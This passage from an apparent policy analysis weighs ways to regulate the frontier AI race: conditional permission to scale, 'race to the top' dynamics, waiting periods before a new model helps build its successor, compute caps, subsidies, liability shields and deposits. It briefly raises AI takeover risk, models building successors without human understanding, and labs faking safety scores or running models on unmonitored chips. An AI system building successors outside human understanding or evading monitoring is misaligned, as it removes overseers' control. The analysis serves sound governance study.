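The effect of permission to scale also depends on which lab earns it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public information, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful. Extra speed for the safest lab may therefore reduce the danger if that lab is already ahead, because it widens the lead. If the safest lab is in second place, the extra speed narrows the gap and gives the leader more reason to cut corners. This is awkward for a regulator, because a rule that favoured leaders would be unfair and would concentrate power in one company.

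Permission to scale could also disrupt the restraint that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes, in which a leader waits for its rival to catch up. A leader with official permission to go faster has less reason to wait, and its rival may take the extra speed as a sign that the race has resumed.

In the model where labs can speed up safety, labs that pace themselves already follow an ideal form of sliding permission, since they move exactly as fast as safety allows. An actual regulator would have to estimate the safety threshold, and its errors could build up. If safety advanced at 50% of full speed but the regulator believed it was 55%, labs would drift further above the threshold every year, and after four years they would be almost five months of safety progress beyond it.

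If labs could speed up safety progress, as supporters of conditional permission expect, this could make each step safer and also allow firms to pace themselves instead of racing. In the earlier example, a hazard rate of 8% a year leads firms to race if safety advances at half of full speed. If safety research raised that speed to 70% of full speed, the same hazard rate would be enough to make pacing possible.

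The firms might not do this safety research without a reward, because the threshold is the same for both. Suppose one firm's work allows both to go faster by a tenth of full speed. Its profit growth rises by 6 points from its own progress and falls by 4 points from its rival's, a net gain of 2 points. If the regulator let only the firm that did the work go faster, that firm would gain the full 6 points, which would triple its reward for the research.

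But two thirds of that larger reward would come from the rival's losses, and it would disappear if the rival could use the same safety methods to earn the same permission. A lab would therefore have a strong reason to keep its best safety research secret.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) uses "Race to the Top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen similar effects with customers and the media.

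In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' race, talented recruits and loyal customers restore some of the progress a team loses by being safe, as a regulator's permission would. They may not restore enough. With five teams and the same numbers as before, restoring 10% of the lost progress reduces the chance of disaster only from 60% to about 56%.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives some theoretical support to the idea that customers reward safety. It models a company that sells access to a language model and several businesses that use it to serve their own customers. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot that sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations. An agency with fewer such accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its competitors. Competition therefore leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's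 total profit. The desire to take business from rivals makes the agencies safer in this model, whereas it speeds up the labs in the earlier one.

The AI developer itself may spend too little on safety, because the fees it charges don't cover the full value of that work. This is a problem for the race to the top, which is supposed to happen among developers. Tsoy also considers only everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. A business notices when its chatbot insults people, but it can't easily tell whether a developer has taken enough care to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

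Companies seem to follow one another on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, published safety frameworks after Anthropic did. Players in the experiment were also more likely to switch to safe moves after a rival had played safe. But imitation can also weaken safety, and all three companies' policies allowed for weaker safeguards if rivals were careless.

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, since a company at the front can do more to raise safety standards at other companies, but its success also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is racing on both safety and capabilities, which leads other companies to do the same. He considers this a bad trade-off because the safety standard Anthropic sets as the "top" is still "woefully inadequate". He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy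 works to some extent from second place, so Anthropic doesn't need to lead. Stories from recruits may also mislead rivals, he adds, since people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices.

The three-lab model gives a rough sense of how much influence a safety-minded lab would need. Two racing labs have a 53% chance of causing a catastrophe, and adding a third lab raises it to 75%. If the third lab persuaded all three labs to spend five times as large a share of their compute on safety, the chance would fall to 53.6%. Even that much influence would only cancel out the danger the third lab added by joining the race. If it instead used its position to secure a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 6%.

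The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because another company might have taken its place. It still supports Mowshowitz's view that spreading good practices is not enough to justify racing at the front. It also suggests that Amodei's campaign for legislation, including limits on how fast labs may go, could do far more good than his company's example.

Conditional permission could strengthen Amodei's "race to the top" by giving safer labs a legal reward in addition to the rewards from recruits and customers. But the strategy also depends on companies publishing safety methods for others to adopt, and a lab would be less willing to publish a method that gave it exclusive permission to scale. A regulator could counter this by giving a lab extra credit when its competitors adopt its methods.

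## Limits on speed that safety scores cannot lift, and other rewards

A lab that can earn extra speed has a reason to keep its best safety methods secret, and its rivals have a reason to cut corners to keep up. A flat limit, which no safety score can lift, removes some of this incentive. The two main versions under discussion in late 2026 were a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor and a cap on the compute a company may use to make models more capable.

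### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Amodei wants Congress to stop companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones during its first 60 to 90 days. An agency could later make the wait much longer. He aims to prevent AI models from building their successors without human understanding. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the idea but would prefer a longer wait.

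Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, safety and security staff are allowed to use the new model during the wait. This gives them a better tool than capability researchers have for two weeks, which slightly favours safety work without anyone having to score it.

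Each waiting period delays a lab by much less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster. During a 60-day wait, a lab does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. Over ten generations, it loses about 100 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar total in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress.

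| Limit | Estimate by | What it delays | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
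| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research | Larsen and Dean | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

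Even that may be generous, since Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to models at least five points better on some capability index than the one already in use, a lab could build a series of models, each four points better than the last, and never wait. elifland and romeo's version of the limit avoids this by allowing a lab to do its research only with models no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months earlier.

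People disagree more sharply about how much Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run matters. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, since a late launch can cost a company a lot of sales without much changing when dangerous capabilities arrive.

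Anthropic says the delay helped it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. More than 100 other employees are moving to safety-related work. Anthropic might have made some of these changes anyway. The delay resembles a gate more than a flat limit, because Anthropic has promised to extend it if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

### Capping the compute for capability research

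Larsen and Dean's proposed cap would slow a company much more. In their example, a company without a cap uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. The cap would cut the research share to 15%.

They call the resulting one-year delay a rough estimate, and a simple calculation gives a similar figure. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI systems. A cut from 64% to 15% leaves a company with 23% of its research compute. With the same amount of labour, progress would run at about 52% of its previous speed (0.23^0.45 ≈ 0.52), so a year's work would take almost two years. The slowdown could be larger, because the cap also covers the compute that runs AI research agents.

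Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable.

A cap set as a share of a company's compute loosens as the company buys more chips. If total compute doubled every six months, a capped company would regain its original amount of research compute after about a year. A company with twice as many chips as its rival would also get twice the allowance, so companies could start competing to buy chips instead of competing on research. Westover suggests avoiding this problem with a fixed limit equal to 10% of what companies spend on compute at the end of 2026.

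Tadepalli's analysis gives some support to limiting compute instead of restricting which models researchers may use. METR had attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute, and that AI's share falls below half once the added compute is counted. elifland and romeo consider caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows a company immediately while a waiting period has longer-lasting benefits.

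Under flat limits, companies can still appear to comply by relabelling capability research as something else. Leicht considers limits on inputs such as compute fairly easy to game. To make relabelling harder, Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This would discourage safety research that also makes models more useful.

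The company would log every job on its chips, classify it, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Larsen and Dean concede that basic checks would not withstand deliberate cheating, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. Lifland argues that waiting periods need similar audits, because a lab could run a forbidden model on chips that nobody was monitoring.

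These are hard auditing problems, but chips and hours are at least easier to count than a model's safety is to judge.

### What a flat limit gives up

Under a flat limit, a developer that makes its models much safer gains no speed. In the earlier worked example, the developer would do 2 units of real safety work, the same as with no reward. Conditional permission could raise that to 5, or cut it to zero if the reward was too large. Whether a flat limit is better depends on how easily developers can fool the assessor.

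Flat limits do give developers less reason to avoid finding out bad news, because a bad test result does not slow them down. Westover points out that a rule based on safety cases gives developers a reason not to release models or run tests in which the models might misbehave. The public may then think AI is less capable, or safer, than it is.

A government could make up for some of the lost incentive by requiring safety work directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for everything else. Each company would publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, so any capability research it hid there would also help its rivals. Auditors would then not have to decide whether the research was really about safety.

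The extra compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who limits both how much service customers lose and how long any new capability is delayed. In the main version of the model, taking the compute from customers, with more taken early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did at most one percentage point better.

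This result depends on the regulator's limit on delays. In the model of three racing labs, where a common rule could slow research for years, slowing down helped far more. A spending requirement also doesn't measure the quality of safety research, so a company could meet it by devoting 25% of its compute to research with very few ideas.

### One permission for everyone

Shared permission lets every developer scale up once the field reaches a common milestone. Pachocki's common limits would work this way if the milestone were a general advance in monitoring AI. Because no developer gets a head start, developers have less reason to race for permission or to hide useful safety methods they discover.

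But each lab may then leave the work to the others. Suppose five labs would each gain $1 billion if all of them could advance, and the necessary research costs $2 billion. Together, the labs would gain $3 billion after paying for it, but a lab that did the research alone would lose $1 billion. A regulator could solve this by charging each lab $400 million and funding the research itself. Officials would then have to choose which research to fund, though, and labs would have little reason to lend their best people to the project.

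The regulator must also decide how many labs have to reach the milestone. If one is enough, a careless lab can advance on a careful rival's work. If all must reach it, a lab that has fallen behind can hold up the leaders.

Shared permission may even encourage safety theatre, because the whole industry gains if the regulator declares too early that the milestone has been reached. When each company earns its own permission, its rivals at least have a reason to point out flaws in its evidence.

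*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes a schedule that avoids some of these problems. Each January 1, the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run. Companies can train up to the new limit if they have registered a plan stating how they expect the model to behave and when they would halt the run. The regulator treats all models submitted by June 30 as if they had arrived together, and on December 31 it approves those that pass. If none passes, it postpones the next increase until one does.

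Under the plan, a company that finishes its training run in one month gains nothing over one that takes six months, because a single success lets every company train the next size of model. Each company still needs approval to sell its own model, so it has a reason of its own to make that model safe. The plan would also let outsiders look for unsafe behaviour in models under review, so companies could expose, and might exaggerate, problems in competitors' models that they had fixed in their own.

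The schedule limits the size of training runs but leaves companies free to race for better methods. One commenter on the plan worried that a lab that suddenly improved its algorithms would use the resulting model internally and never submit it. The same commenter expected a regulator to stop approving models as they neared superintelligence, because all of them would be at least somewhat dangerous. The plan also sets a fixed date for the regulator's decisions, and drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines seem to have had more safety problems later.

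### Paying for safety with money

Governments can reward safety with money, which does not directly allow a developer to go faster. Tsoy compares fines, subsidies and audits in a model of a developer that sells its AI to competing businesses. When those businesses also do safety work, total investment in safety is proportional to (b/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where b measures how much safety failures cost a business, λ is the price of its safety work, and β sets how quickly that work reduces accidents.

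With β = 1, doubling the cost of accidents through fines raises safety investment by about 41%, as does halving the price of safety work with a subsidy. The fine reduces profits and might slow the adoption of AI, while the subsidy raises profits at the government's expense. If the developer already does so much safety work that the businesses do none, the government has to subsidise the developer instead.

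Tsoy also considers an audit that requires the developer to do a minimum amount of safety work. The businesses may do less safety work in response, but the total does not fall. A very strict requirement could drive the developer out of the market. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, by contrast, a weak rule could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference partly to that paper's simpler assumptions about the cost of safety work.

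Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly, so companies in the model can't fake safety work. The model therefore can't show whether subsidies lead to less faking than permission to scale does. A real company could claim a subsidy for relabelled capability research, or for work it had already done, which is how one drug company got a priority review voucher.

A government could also change the price of compute. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager study how that price affects spending on safety. Their formula for safety, s = A·X^α·p^(−θ), can illustrate why it matters whether compute becomes cheaper for safety or for capability. Suppose again that α = 0.5 and θ = 1, that X is the compute a company uses for safety, and that its performance p is proportional to the compute it uses for capability.

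If compute halves in price and the company buys twice as much for both performance and safety, its safety falls by 29%, because the gain in performance outweighs the extra safety work. If only safety compute becomes cheaper and the company buys twice as much of it, safety rises by 41%.

However, the company may not spend the subsidy on safety. Suppose it was spending $1 billion on safety compute and $9 billion on capability. If the government paid half the cost of its safety compute, the company could buy the same amount and move the $500 million it saved to capability. Performance would rise by 5.6% and safety would fall by about 5%. To prevent this, the government could subsidise only safety compute above what the company was already using, or tax capability compute to pay for the subsidy.

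Safety subsidies may also be too small to motivate labs. A one-month head start might be worth $17 billion, and few governments would offer each lab that much. But smaller rewards also give labs less reason to cheat.

### Protection from lawsuits

A cheaper option for the government is to protect developers from some lawsuits if an assessor certifies them as safe. This protection could be worth a lot to a company facing large claims, and it would not let the company scale any faster. It might also encourage cautious companies to release useful products they would otherwise hold back.

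Protection from liability also weakens one of a developer's main reasons to care about real safety. In the worked example, suppose certification is worth 3 per point and the protection halves L from 2 to 1, where L is the value to the developer of the harm that a unit of real work prevents. A unit of real work is then worth 4 and a unit of score-only work 4.5, so the developer switches entirely to score-only work. With full liability, the same reward would have led the developer to do 5 units of real work.

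Amodei opposes this kind of protection. He writes, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". He also rejects the view that liability is enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A milder version would let a developer use its certificate in court as evidence that it had been careful, but the court could still find that it had not. That would keep more of the incentive for real safety work, though the certificate would be worth less to the developer.

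### Steps, slopes, deposits and expiry dates

A government that still prefers conditional permission has to decide how much speed to allow for each improvement in safety. In the earlier example of faking, where each faked point cost $5 million, a developer would fake up to 20 points to pass a gate worth $100 million. If the regulator spread the same reward evenly over 100 points, each point would be worth only $1 million, and faking points would lose money. Small errors in the score would also matter less, whereas at a gate they can determine whether a developer passes.

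But the slope also makes each point earned through real safety work worth less, and it gives some extra speed to developers with terrible scores. It can fail when the stakes are high. If full permission were worth $1 billion, each point would be worth $10 million, and every developer would gain by faking the maximum score.

A compromise would be to allow no extra speed below a score of 50, raise the allowance steadily from 50 to 80, and hold it constant above 80. If the full allowance were worth $100 million, each point between 50 and 80 would be worth about $3.3 million, which is still less than the cost of faking a point. The cap would also limit how much risk a developer could add after a major safety breakthrough.

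Deposits would discourage developers from applying with weak evidence. Suppose permission is worth $1 billion and an applicant must put down $500 million, which it loses if it fails. A developer with a 90% chance of passing expects to gain $850 million by applying. A developer with a 20% chance expects to lose $200 million, so it would do better to wait until its model was safer. Without a deposit, both would apply. The regulator could also hold the deposit for some years after approval and take it if an audit found that the developer had faked its evidence.

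A deposit this large would keep out most start-ups, so the regulator would have to set it in proportion to a company's revenue. The deposit would also put more pressure on assessors, because a failing grade would immediately cost the applicant $500 million. A developer should not lose its deposit merely for reporting an accident, because that would give it a strong reason to keep accidents secret.

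An expiry date would spare the regulator a fight over withdrawing permission, like the FDA's over Makena. But a developer whose permission is about to run out may rush to start the largest training run it can. Short permissions also leave little time for careful assessment. A review as long as METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic would take up most of a three-month permission. If permission instead expired after the developer had used a set amount of compute, the developer would no longer have that reason to rush, and one that scaled slowly would need fewer reviews.
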